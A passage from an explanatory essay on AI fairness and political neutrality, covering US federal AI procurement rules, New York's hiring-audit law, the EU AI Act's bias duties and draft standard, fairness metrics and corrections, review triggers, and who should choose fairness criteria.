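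Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and almost all mention of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.

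The next day, a Pentagon memo called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract language to enforce both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells one model to both buyers could therefore face two standards.

### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose one angry user asks why the United States pays for a "racist" border force, and another asks why the army isn't stopping an "invasion". The table shows how four ways of answering them would probably fare, assuming every factual claim in the answers is true.

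| The model's behaviour | OpenAI's definition | Anthropic's even-handedness | The order's neutrality principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each user, equally angrily | Fails, because it amplifies the slant | Passes | Probably passes, because the users prompted it |
| Politely declines to answer either | Fails, unless it has a valid reason | Probably fails, because it helps neither | Probably passes |
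| Argues for a stricter border to both, on its developer's published instructions | Fails | Fails | Disputable |
| Gives both the main arguments on each side, including systemic racism as one explanation | Passes | Passes | Disputable |

The third row is disputable because the order lets developers disclose ideological judgments but also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In the fourth row, an official might see the mention of systemic racism as DEI or as an accurate report of what one side believes.

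### Can a model be neutral at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can fully achieve it. Moderate views between left and right are political positions too, it argues, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance. The paper also describes practical obstacles, including slant in the training text and among human raters, and randomness in a model's answers, which can make single replies biased even if the average is neutral.

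They recommend approximating neutrality instead, and describe eight ways to do it, each with a cost. In a single answer, a model can:

- refuse, which is safe but unhelpful
- give related information without answering directly, which may confuse the user
- present all reasonable views, which takes longer and can make weak claims look respectable
- take a side but label the answer as biased, which may still influence people

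Across many answers, a model can approach neutrality by treating all users alike or by reflecting each user's own views. Its developer can also publish its biases, which relies on the whole market, where users could choose among models with different slants. Some of these methods conflict. A model that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear is neutral in that it reflects their views, but it doesn't treat them alike. Fisher and colleagues also count refusal as a way of approaching neutrality, whereas OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as bias.

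One reply to the impossibility argument, discussed in the literature, is that neutrality can apply to a developer's reasons instead of to the effects. A developer might have a model explain the main positions on abortion because users should make up their own minds, not because one position is better. This policy may help one side more than the other, and it depends on valuing tolerance and independent judgment. But few people who complain of political bias want a model to be neutral about tolerance, so the argument rules out a stricter neutrality than most of them are asking for.

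Neutral reasons still don't determine which questions a model should treat as open. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to give several views on political opinions but to answer directly about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave several views on 99% of the opinion questions and answered 65% of the rights questions directly, although it also classified the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of the rights questions. Whether that was too neutral depends on whether those rights are still a matter of political debate.

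## How should a system be designed if its definition of fairness may change?

Developers must define fairness before they can test a system for it, whether the system answers political questions or screens job applicants. A change in the law, new evidence or a shift in public opinion may give them reason to revise that definition while the system is still in use.

### New York's ratio and Europe's open-ended duty

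Laws differ in how much they let companies choose their own measure of fairness. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, specifies the statistic. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the category with the highest rate.

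The law sets no pass mark. If a tool selects 30% of white men and 12% of Black women, the employer has to publish a ratio of 0.4 but can keep using the tool under this law. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool works, since one that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software.

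The European Union's AI Act requires companies to address bias but does not specify a statistic for measuring it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures" against any they find and address their assumptions about what the data measure. The article sets no maximum gap between groups.

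These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, credit, education and welfare. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. So if a company redesigned an old hiring tool in 2028 to make it fairer, the tool could come under the full rules, which gives the company a reason not to redesign it.

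A technical standard, prEN 18283, will fill in some of the detail. The Commission requested it, and the European standards bodies circulated a working draft in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a draft dated November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that companies that follow a standard gain a legal presumption that they comply once the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Following a draft does not give them this presumption.

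The draft covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so companies partly set the norm by which others will judge them. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how a developer identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then chooses and justifies a measure for each risk. The developer must also decide which errors it will tolerate before it runs the tests. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation.

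| | New York City's law | The European draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measure | The city | The developer, who must justify it |
| Measure | Ratio of selection rates | Any that suits the risk |
| Largest acceptable gap | None set | The developer sets it before testing |
| Who tests | An independent auditor | Usually the developer |
| What the public sees | A summary with the selection rates and ratios | No right to see the bias profile |

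New York's fixed measure makes employers easy to compare, but it can't be adapted to a tool that mainly errs by missing qualified people. A European developer can choose a measure to suit its tool, but only the company and the authorities can see whether it chose well. The drafting of the European standards is also fairly closed. The Commission asked two private organisations to write them, and *Standardised bias?*, a 2025 critique, questions whether such bodies can legitimately settle matters of fundamental rights. In 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, arranged to ask the Commission whether it has the legal means to require more openness.

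### Why developers can't program in European equality law

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European discrimination law is too contextual for a developer to build its definition of discrimination into a system. Judges decide in each case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large a gap matters and whether there is a good reason for it. They have never adopted a general numerical threshold like the American four-fifths rule, and they often rely on argument and common sense instead of statistics.

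A recent dispute over Facebook shows the difficulty. Napolitano reports that the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France both found in 2025 that Facebook discriminated in how it delivered job adverts. In France, women were 93% of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw adverts for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its software selects the people most likely to be interested, just as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The percentages can't show whether job adverts are comparable to sports adverts.

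Wachter and colleagues propose a statistical measure, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges to interpret. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejected applicants than of the accepted ones, after sorting applicants by some legitimate factor. Suppose a company receives 100 applications for engineering jobs, 20 of them from women, and hires half of each sex. It also receives 100 for marketing jobs, 80 of them from women, and hires a tenth of each sex. Overall, women are 30% of those hired and 59% of those rejected. Within each department, women make up the same share of those hired as of those rejected. A judge would still have to decide whether sorting by department is legitimate, which may depend on whether the company steered women towards marketing.

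This objection is strong against a program that certifies its own legality but weaker against testing in general, because a company can calculate the disparity automatically and have a lawyer interpret it.

### Whether to predict at all, and what

Before choosing a criterion, an institution should ask whether prediction will help. Narayanan points out that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders test whether their products predict job performance. German reporters found that one tool for analysing video interviews scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A bias audit could easily miss this if men and women were equally likely to own bookshelves.

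A prediction also has to be accurate enough to justify the action that follows. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so a court should detain only people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a court could satisfy any fairness criterion and still be wrong to jail people based on risk scores. Other survey questions might produce a different tradeoff between liberty and safety, but few courts have tried to estimate one.

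Even a useful predictive model may cost too much. Suppose a city has €1 million for family support at €1,000 a place, and 40% of eligible families are in serious need. If the city gives out 1,000 places by lottery, it reaches about 400 families in serious need. If it spends €200,000 on a predictive model, it can afford only 800 places, and half of them must go to families in serious need to match the lottery. The computer scientist Juan Perdomo, whose research Narayanan discusses, has identified conditions under which widening access does more good than improving targeting.

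The next choice is the target, which can matter more than the criterion, as it did when American hospitals used patients' costs to stand in for their needs. A model can accurately predict the wrong target. In Narayanan's example, a college predicts which students will drop out so that it can offer them help. One student is struggling academically, and another plans to leave for a well-funded start-up. The model may be right about both, but only the first would gain much from counselling. The college wants to know whom its help would benefit, and for that it needs evidence about how similar students fare with and without the help.

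### Starting from the harm of each error

Once the target is settled, the developer can ask what each kind of mistake does to the person it affects. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, turn the answer into a formula. They give each false negative a cost α and each false positive a cost β, and choose the model that minimises

Σ Wᵢ × (α × FNRᵢ + β × FPRᵢ),

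where FNRᵢ and FPRᵢ are the error rates in group i and Wᵢ is that group's share of the population. They also require the groups' false negative rates to be within a small tolerance of each other, such as five percentage points, instead of exactly equal. For cancer screening they would make α more than ten times β, because a missed cancer delays treatment, while a false alarm leads only to another test.

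In an invented example of the effect the tolerance can have, a clinic screens 1,000 people in each of two groups and can use a low or a high cut-off for each group. The clinic counts a missed cancer as 20 units of harm and a needless recall as 1.

| | Group A, low cut-off | Group A, high cut-off | Group B, low cut-off | Group B, high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
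| Healthy people recalled | 200 | 100 | 150 | 70 |
| Total harm | 400 | 500 | 350 | 370 |

The low cut-off does the least harm in both groups, but it misses 10% of cancers in group A and 20% in group B. To bring the gap within five points, the clinic would have to use the high cut-off for group A. Ten more people in that group would then have an undetected cancer, and nobody in group B would benefit. Wu and colleagues weight rates instead of counting errors, but their formula also leads to the low cut-off here. The gap is a good reason to look for a better scan for group B, but not to use a worse cut-off for group A. In their textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors likewise treat fairness measures as diagnostics, never as constraints that a model has to satisfy.

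It is also easy to confuse false positives with false negatives. Wu and colleagues think that wrongly refusing someone a credit card does more harm than wrongly granting one. They suggest a ratio that puts nearly all the weight on false positives, but then give a formula that counts only false negatives. Developers can avoid such slips by first writing down in ordinary words who gets hurt and how.

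### When corrections help

If the developer then finds a gap that seems unfair, a common correction is to give each group its own cut-off after training. Narla tested one widely used program for this in eight evaluations on seven datasets, which covered criminal justice, income, bar exams, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and education. The program was meant to equalise selection rates, and Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

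| Gap before the correction | Models tested | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 percentage points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The correction helped most where the gap was large. All five failures in the top row have a technical explanation. Four came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single person could determine the size of the gap. Among groups of at least 30 people, the correction shrank the gap for 13 of the 14 models. The fifth failure was a model of students' results whose gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. That gap fell to 0.7 points when Narla chose the cut-offs using records that the model had not been trained on.

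The failures in the bottom row are small. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, and most researchers would still accept a gap of that size. With only four models, these failures are weak evidence that corrections generally widen the gap when groups are already close.

A more worrying result came from a model of consumer loans. Before the correction, it predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model had gone from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% of every income group, when only 20% defaulted. Part of this increase came from the program's different way of measuring accuracy, which Narla did not test separately. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed the increase, which is a good reason to publish the rates as well, as New York requires.

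### Keeping the parts separate

A system is easier to revise if its developers keep the risk score, the threshold and the resulting action separate. The developers can estimate the risk, while a court or a council decides how much risk justifies acting. If the council later concludes that needless investigations do more harm than it had thought, it can raise the threshold without waiting for a new model, as Amsterdam could have done with Smart Check.

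Separation doesn't help with every kind of revision:

| What people come to believe | What has to change |
|---|---|
| One kind of mistake is worse than they thought | The threshold |
| They have been comparing the wrong rates | The audit, and perhaps the threshold or model |
| The recorded outcome doesn't measure what matters | The target, so developers need new data and a new model |
| Nobody should make this decision by prediction | The institution's whole procedure |

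Separate thresholds also make it possible to treat groups differently, which may be unlawful. The developers can't be entirely neutral about thresholds, since a score that is reliable around 0.5 may be unreliable around 0.9. They should test the score over the whole range of thresholds that officials might use.

Officials who revise a system need to know why their predecessors built it as they did. A useful record would state the target and its known faults, the harm each error does, which criteria the developers rejected and why, and who had the authority to decide. The European bias profile covers part of this.

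Developers also need data on group membership, or they can't test the system against a new criterion. Article 4a of the EU's amended AI Act lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if other data wouldn't be enough. But they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Although this protects people from misuse of their data, a bias corrected by one standard may reappear under the next, when developers may no longer have the data to detect it.

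Keeping counts instead of personal records can reduce this conflict. For each group, the developer could store how many people received each score and how many of them had the outcome. An auditor could use those counts years later to calculate selection rates, error rates or calibration at any threshold. The developer would have to merge very small groups so that nobody could identify individuals, and the counts wouldn't cover groups that nobody had thought to include. Amsterdam, for example, found a disadvantage for parents only because it still had the data to check for one.

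### Dates and triggers for review

A system can also become less fair while its definition of fairness stays the same, because the applicants change or someone retrains the model. Narla recommends a monitor that adds up small excesses over time. Suppose the acceptable gap is 10 points and the monitor ignores the first point above that. If the gap is 14 points every month, the monitor adds 3 points each month and raises an alarm once the total passes 10, which happens in the fourth month. An inspector who reacted only to monthly gaps above 15 points would never notice. Narla tested the monitor only on simulated changes, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise in practice.

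Jing Tian and colleagues propose a broader approach, Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness (FAIR), in *Management Information Systems Quarterly* (2026). Tian told Livingston (2026), in *Q&A*, that organisations should manage fairness continuously, as they do cybersecurity. They would divide each system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents would monitor each part for disparities and test possible fixes, while people would judge which disparities matter and approve any changes. A central team would set organisation-wide minimum standards, and decisions with higher stakes would get more human oversight. A shop could let its product recommendations adjust automatically, but a hospital shouldn't allow this for a tool that decides who gets treatment.

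Dividing a system into layers makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. But an AI agent can only watch for disparities that someone has told it to measure. It might detect that a false positive rate has drifted, but not that the public has stopped caring about false positive rates or that a court has reinterpreted the law.

Reviews therefore need other triggers as well, such as a change in the law, a new use for the tool, evidence that the target is faulty, or a run of successful appeals from one kind of applicant. A fixed date is also useful because it forces a review even when nobody has complained. It would also help if the system lost its authorisation when a review was missed, since an organisation that is happy with a tool has little reason to review it.

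### Who should decide

Software developers often choose the criterion by default. Narayanan objects that in the public sector they have no authority to make this choice, and may pick whatever is technically convenient. He thinks how much inequality a company or agency should correct should be decided through democratic politics, because an expert's argument won't survive if most of the public rejects its conclusion. But a majority can neglect the people a system affects most.

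Mengchen Dong and colleagues found evidence of such neglect in three surveys of over 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). They asked participants to choose between two ways of processing a claim for welfare benefits. For example, a human official might take eight weeks, while an AI system would be faster but raise the risk of a wrongful rejection by 5% to 30%. The American sample was representative of the population, with about 20% receiving benefits. The British sample was split evenly between people who received Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households, and people who didn't.

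Many people accepted slightly more errors in exchange for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant. Participants also guessed what the other group would choose. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

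These were hypothetical choices about speed and error, so they don't show which fairness criterion recipients would prefer, but they do show why an average can mislead. Suppose 40% of recipients would accept an AI system, compared with 70% of other people. If recipients are a fifth of the population, a national survey will find 64% support for the system even though most recipients would refuse it.

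One response is to let the people affected help design the system. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from donors to organisations that serve the poor. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible deliveries, and the researchers used each person's choices to build a model of that person's priorities, such as short journeys or the needs of poor areas. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by giving each recipient points for its place in each one. Nobody has to choose an abstract definition of fairness under this approach, but someone still has to decide who takes part and how much each group's vote counts.

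Choosing between concrete options may also be the only way to find out what people value. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank goals such as liberty and security in the abstract, and instead discover their priorities by comparing particular policies. So the developers could show a council three possible thresholds, with the number of people in each group that each threshold would wrongly flag or miss, rather than ask whether it prefers calibration or equal error rates.

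In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a fair system must both satisfy formal criteria and seem fair to the people it evaluates. They have not yet tested their framework, which they plan to develop through workshops and interviews. Consulting people can reveal harms that a formal test misses, such as disrespectful treatment. But Lindermayr and colleagues also point out that people often have an incomplete or mistaken picture of how a system works. A company could make an unfair system seem fair with a friendly explanation, so people's approval can't be a requirement unless they know enough about the system to recognize when it is unfair.

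Consultation is also of little use if objections can't stop a system. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop Smart Check more than a year before the city did.

### Changing the institution instead of the metric

Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the conflict between criteria looks inescapable only because researchers concentrate on a single moment of decision. He calls their approach formal fairness and proposes a "substantive" one, which considers the inequality before the decision and the harm that follows it. This suggests that an institution could work to reduce the inequality that makes one group look riskier, or change the decision so that a bad score does less damage. For example, a state could jail far fewer people before trial and offer the rest help, such as transport to court, instead of searching for the fairest way to choose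 whom to jail. The theorems would still be true, but failing to meet one of the criteria would do much less harm.

Narayanan reaches a similar view by looking at what happened after courts adopted risk scores. In Kentucky, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties used the scores to release more people, while judges in more racially mixed cities changed their decisions less. Bias in the tool did not cause the gap. Within each county, releases rose about equally for both races. An audit of the scores alone could not have found the gap, and a new formula would not have fixed it. The European draft standard might miss it too, because it recommends but does not require testing a system's real-world outcomes.

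He also wants stronger rights to an explanation and an appeal. These rights are especially useful when definitions may change, because people can have errors in their files corrected under any definition of fairness. The main purpose of appeals is to correct mistakes, so the survey finding that they hardly raise trust is a weak objection.

This case for reform faces good objections. A judge has to decide tomorrow's bail hearings whether or not the legislature ever acts, and the choice of fairness criterion affects the people in those hearings. Some scarcity will also remain after any reform. If there are more patients than kidneys, doctors need a way to rank the patients, and a low rank will always do harm. Narayanan concedes that movements to reform institutions have a mixed record and that redistribution is unpopular in the United States.

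Metrics can also lead to reform. The error rates that ProPublica published made many people who had never thought about bail care about risk scores. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of biased algorithms with several changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener that was biased against women. He worries that a narrow repair can distract people from a broken institution, but accepts that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger ones. Until someone tests this, an institution has no good reason to postpone a repair that would help people now, unless it would use up money or attention that a planned reform needs.

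### Fixing a standard or revising it

Once a standard is written into software, contracts and law, people may keep following it after the reasons for it have weakened. American laboratories adjusted estimates of kidney function for race for more than 20 years. A harmonised European standard could have a similar effect, because a company that moved to a better measure might lose the legal presumption that it complies with the law.

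Frequent revision causes problems of its own. If a lender changes its criterion every year, applicants can't tell how they will be judged, and two people with identical files can get different decisions because one applied in December and the other in January. The person who was refused can object to being treated worse than the other, even if both rules were defensible. Revision also makes it harder to tell whether a system is improving, because this year's figures don't measure the same thing as last year's.

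The more serious danger is that an organisation will choose whichever metric makes its system look fairest. Smart Check's original version looked unfair to different groups by different measures, so a less scrupulous city could have reported only the measure it preferred. An unfair system can also pass a test by chance. If it has a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one. Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that reports only its best result will still look better than it should.

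The European draft's rule that developers set their tolerances before testing is a good defence against this, and it could apply to revisions too. An organisation that wants a new criterion could publish its reasons first, then test the old and new versions of the system by both criteria on the same data. Everyone will then be able to see if a gap that was unacceptable under the old criterion is acceptable under the new one. Someone outside the organisation should approve the change, because staff who know roughly how the system performs can predict which measure it will score better on.

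Some parts of a system can be easier to change than others. An agency could adjust a threshold every year but require a public vote to change the target or to end the right of appeal. It could also announce when a new rule takes effect, so that applicants know which rule applies to them.

The agency also has to decide what it owes to people it judged under the old rule. It can reopen a case in which it refused benefits and pay the missed amount, but it can't undo months spent in jail. Even when a remedy is possible, it may depend on old records, as it did when Black patients' transplant waiting times were corrected.
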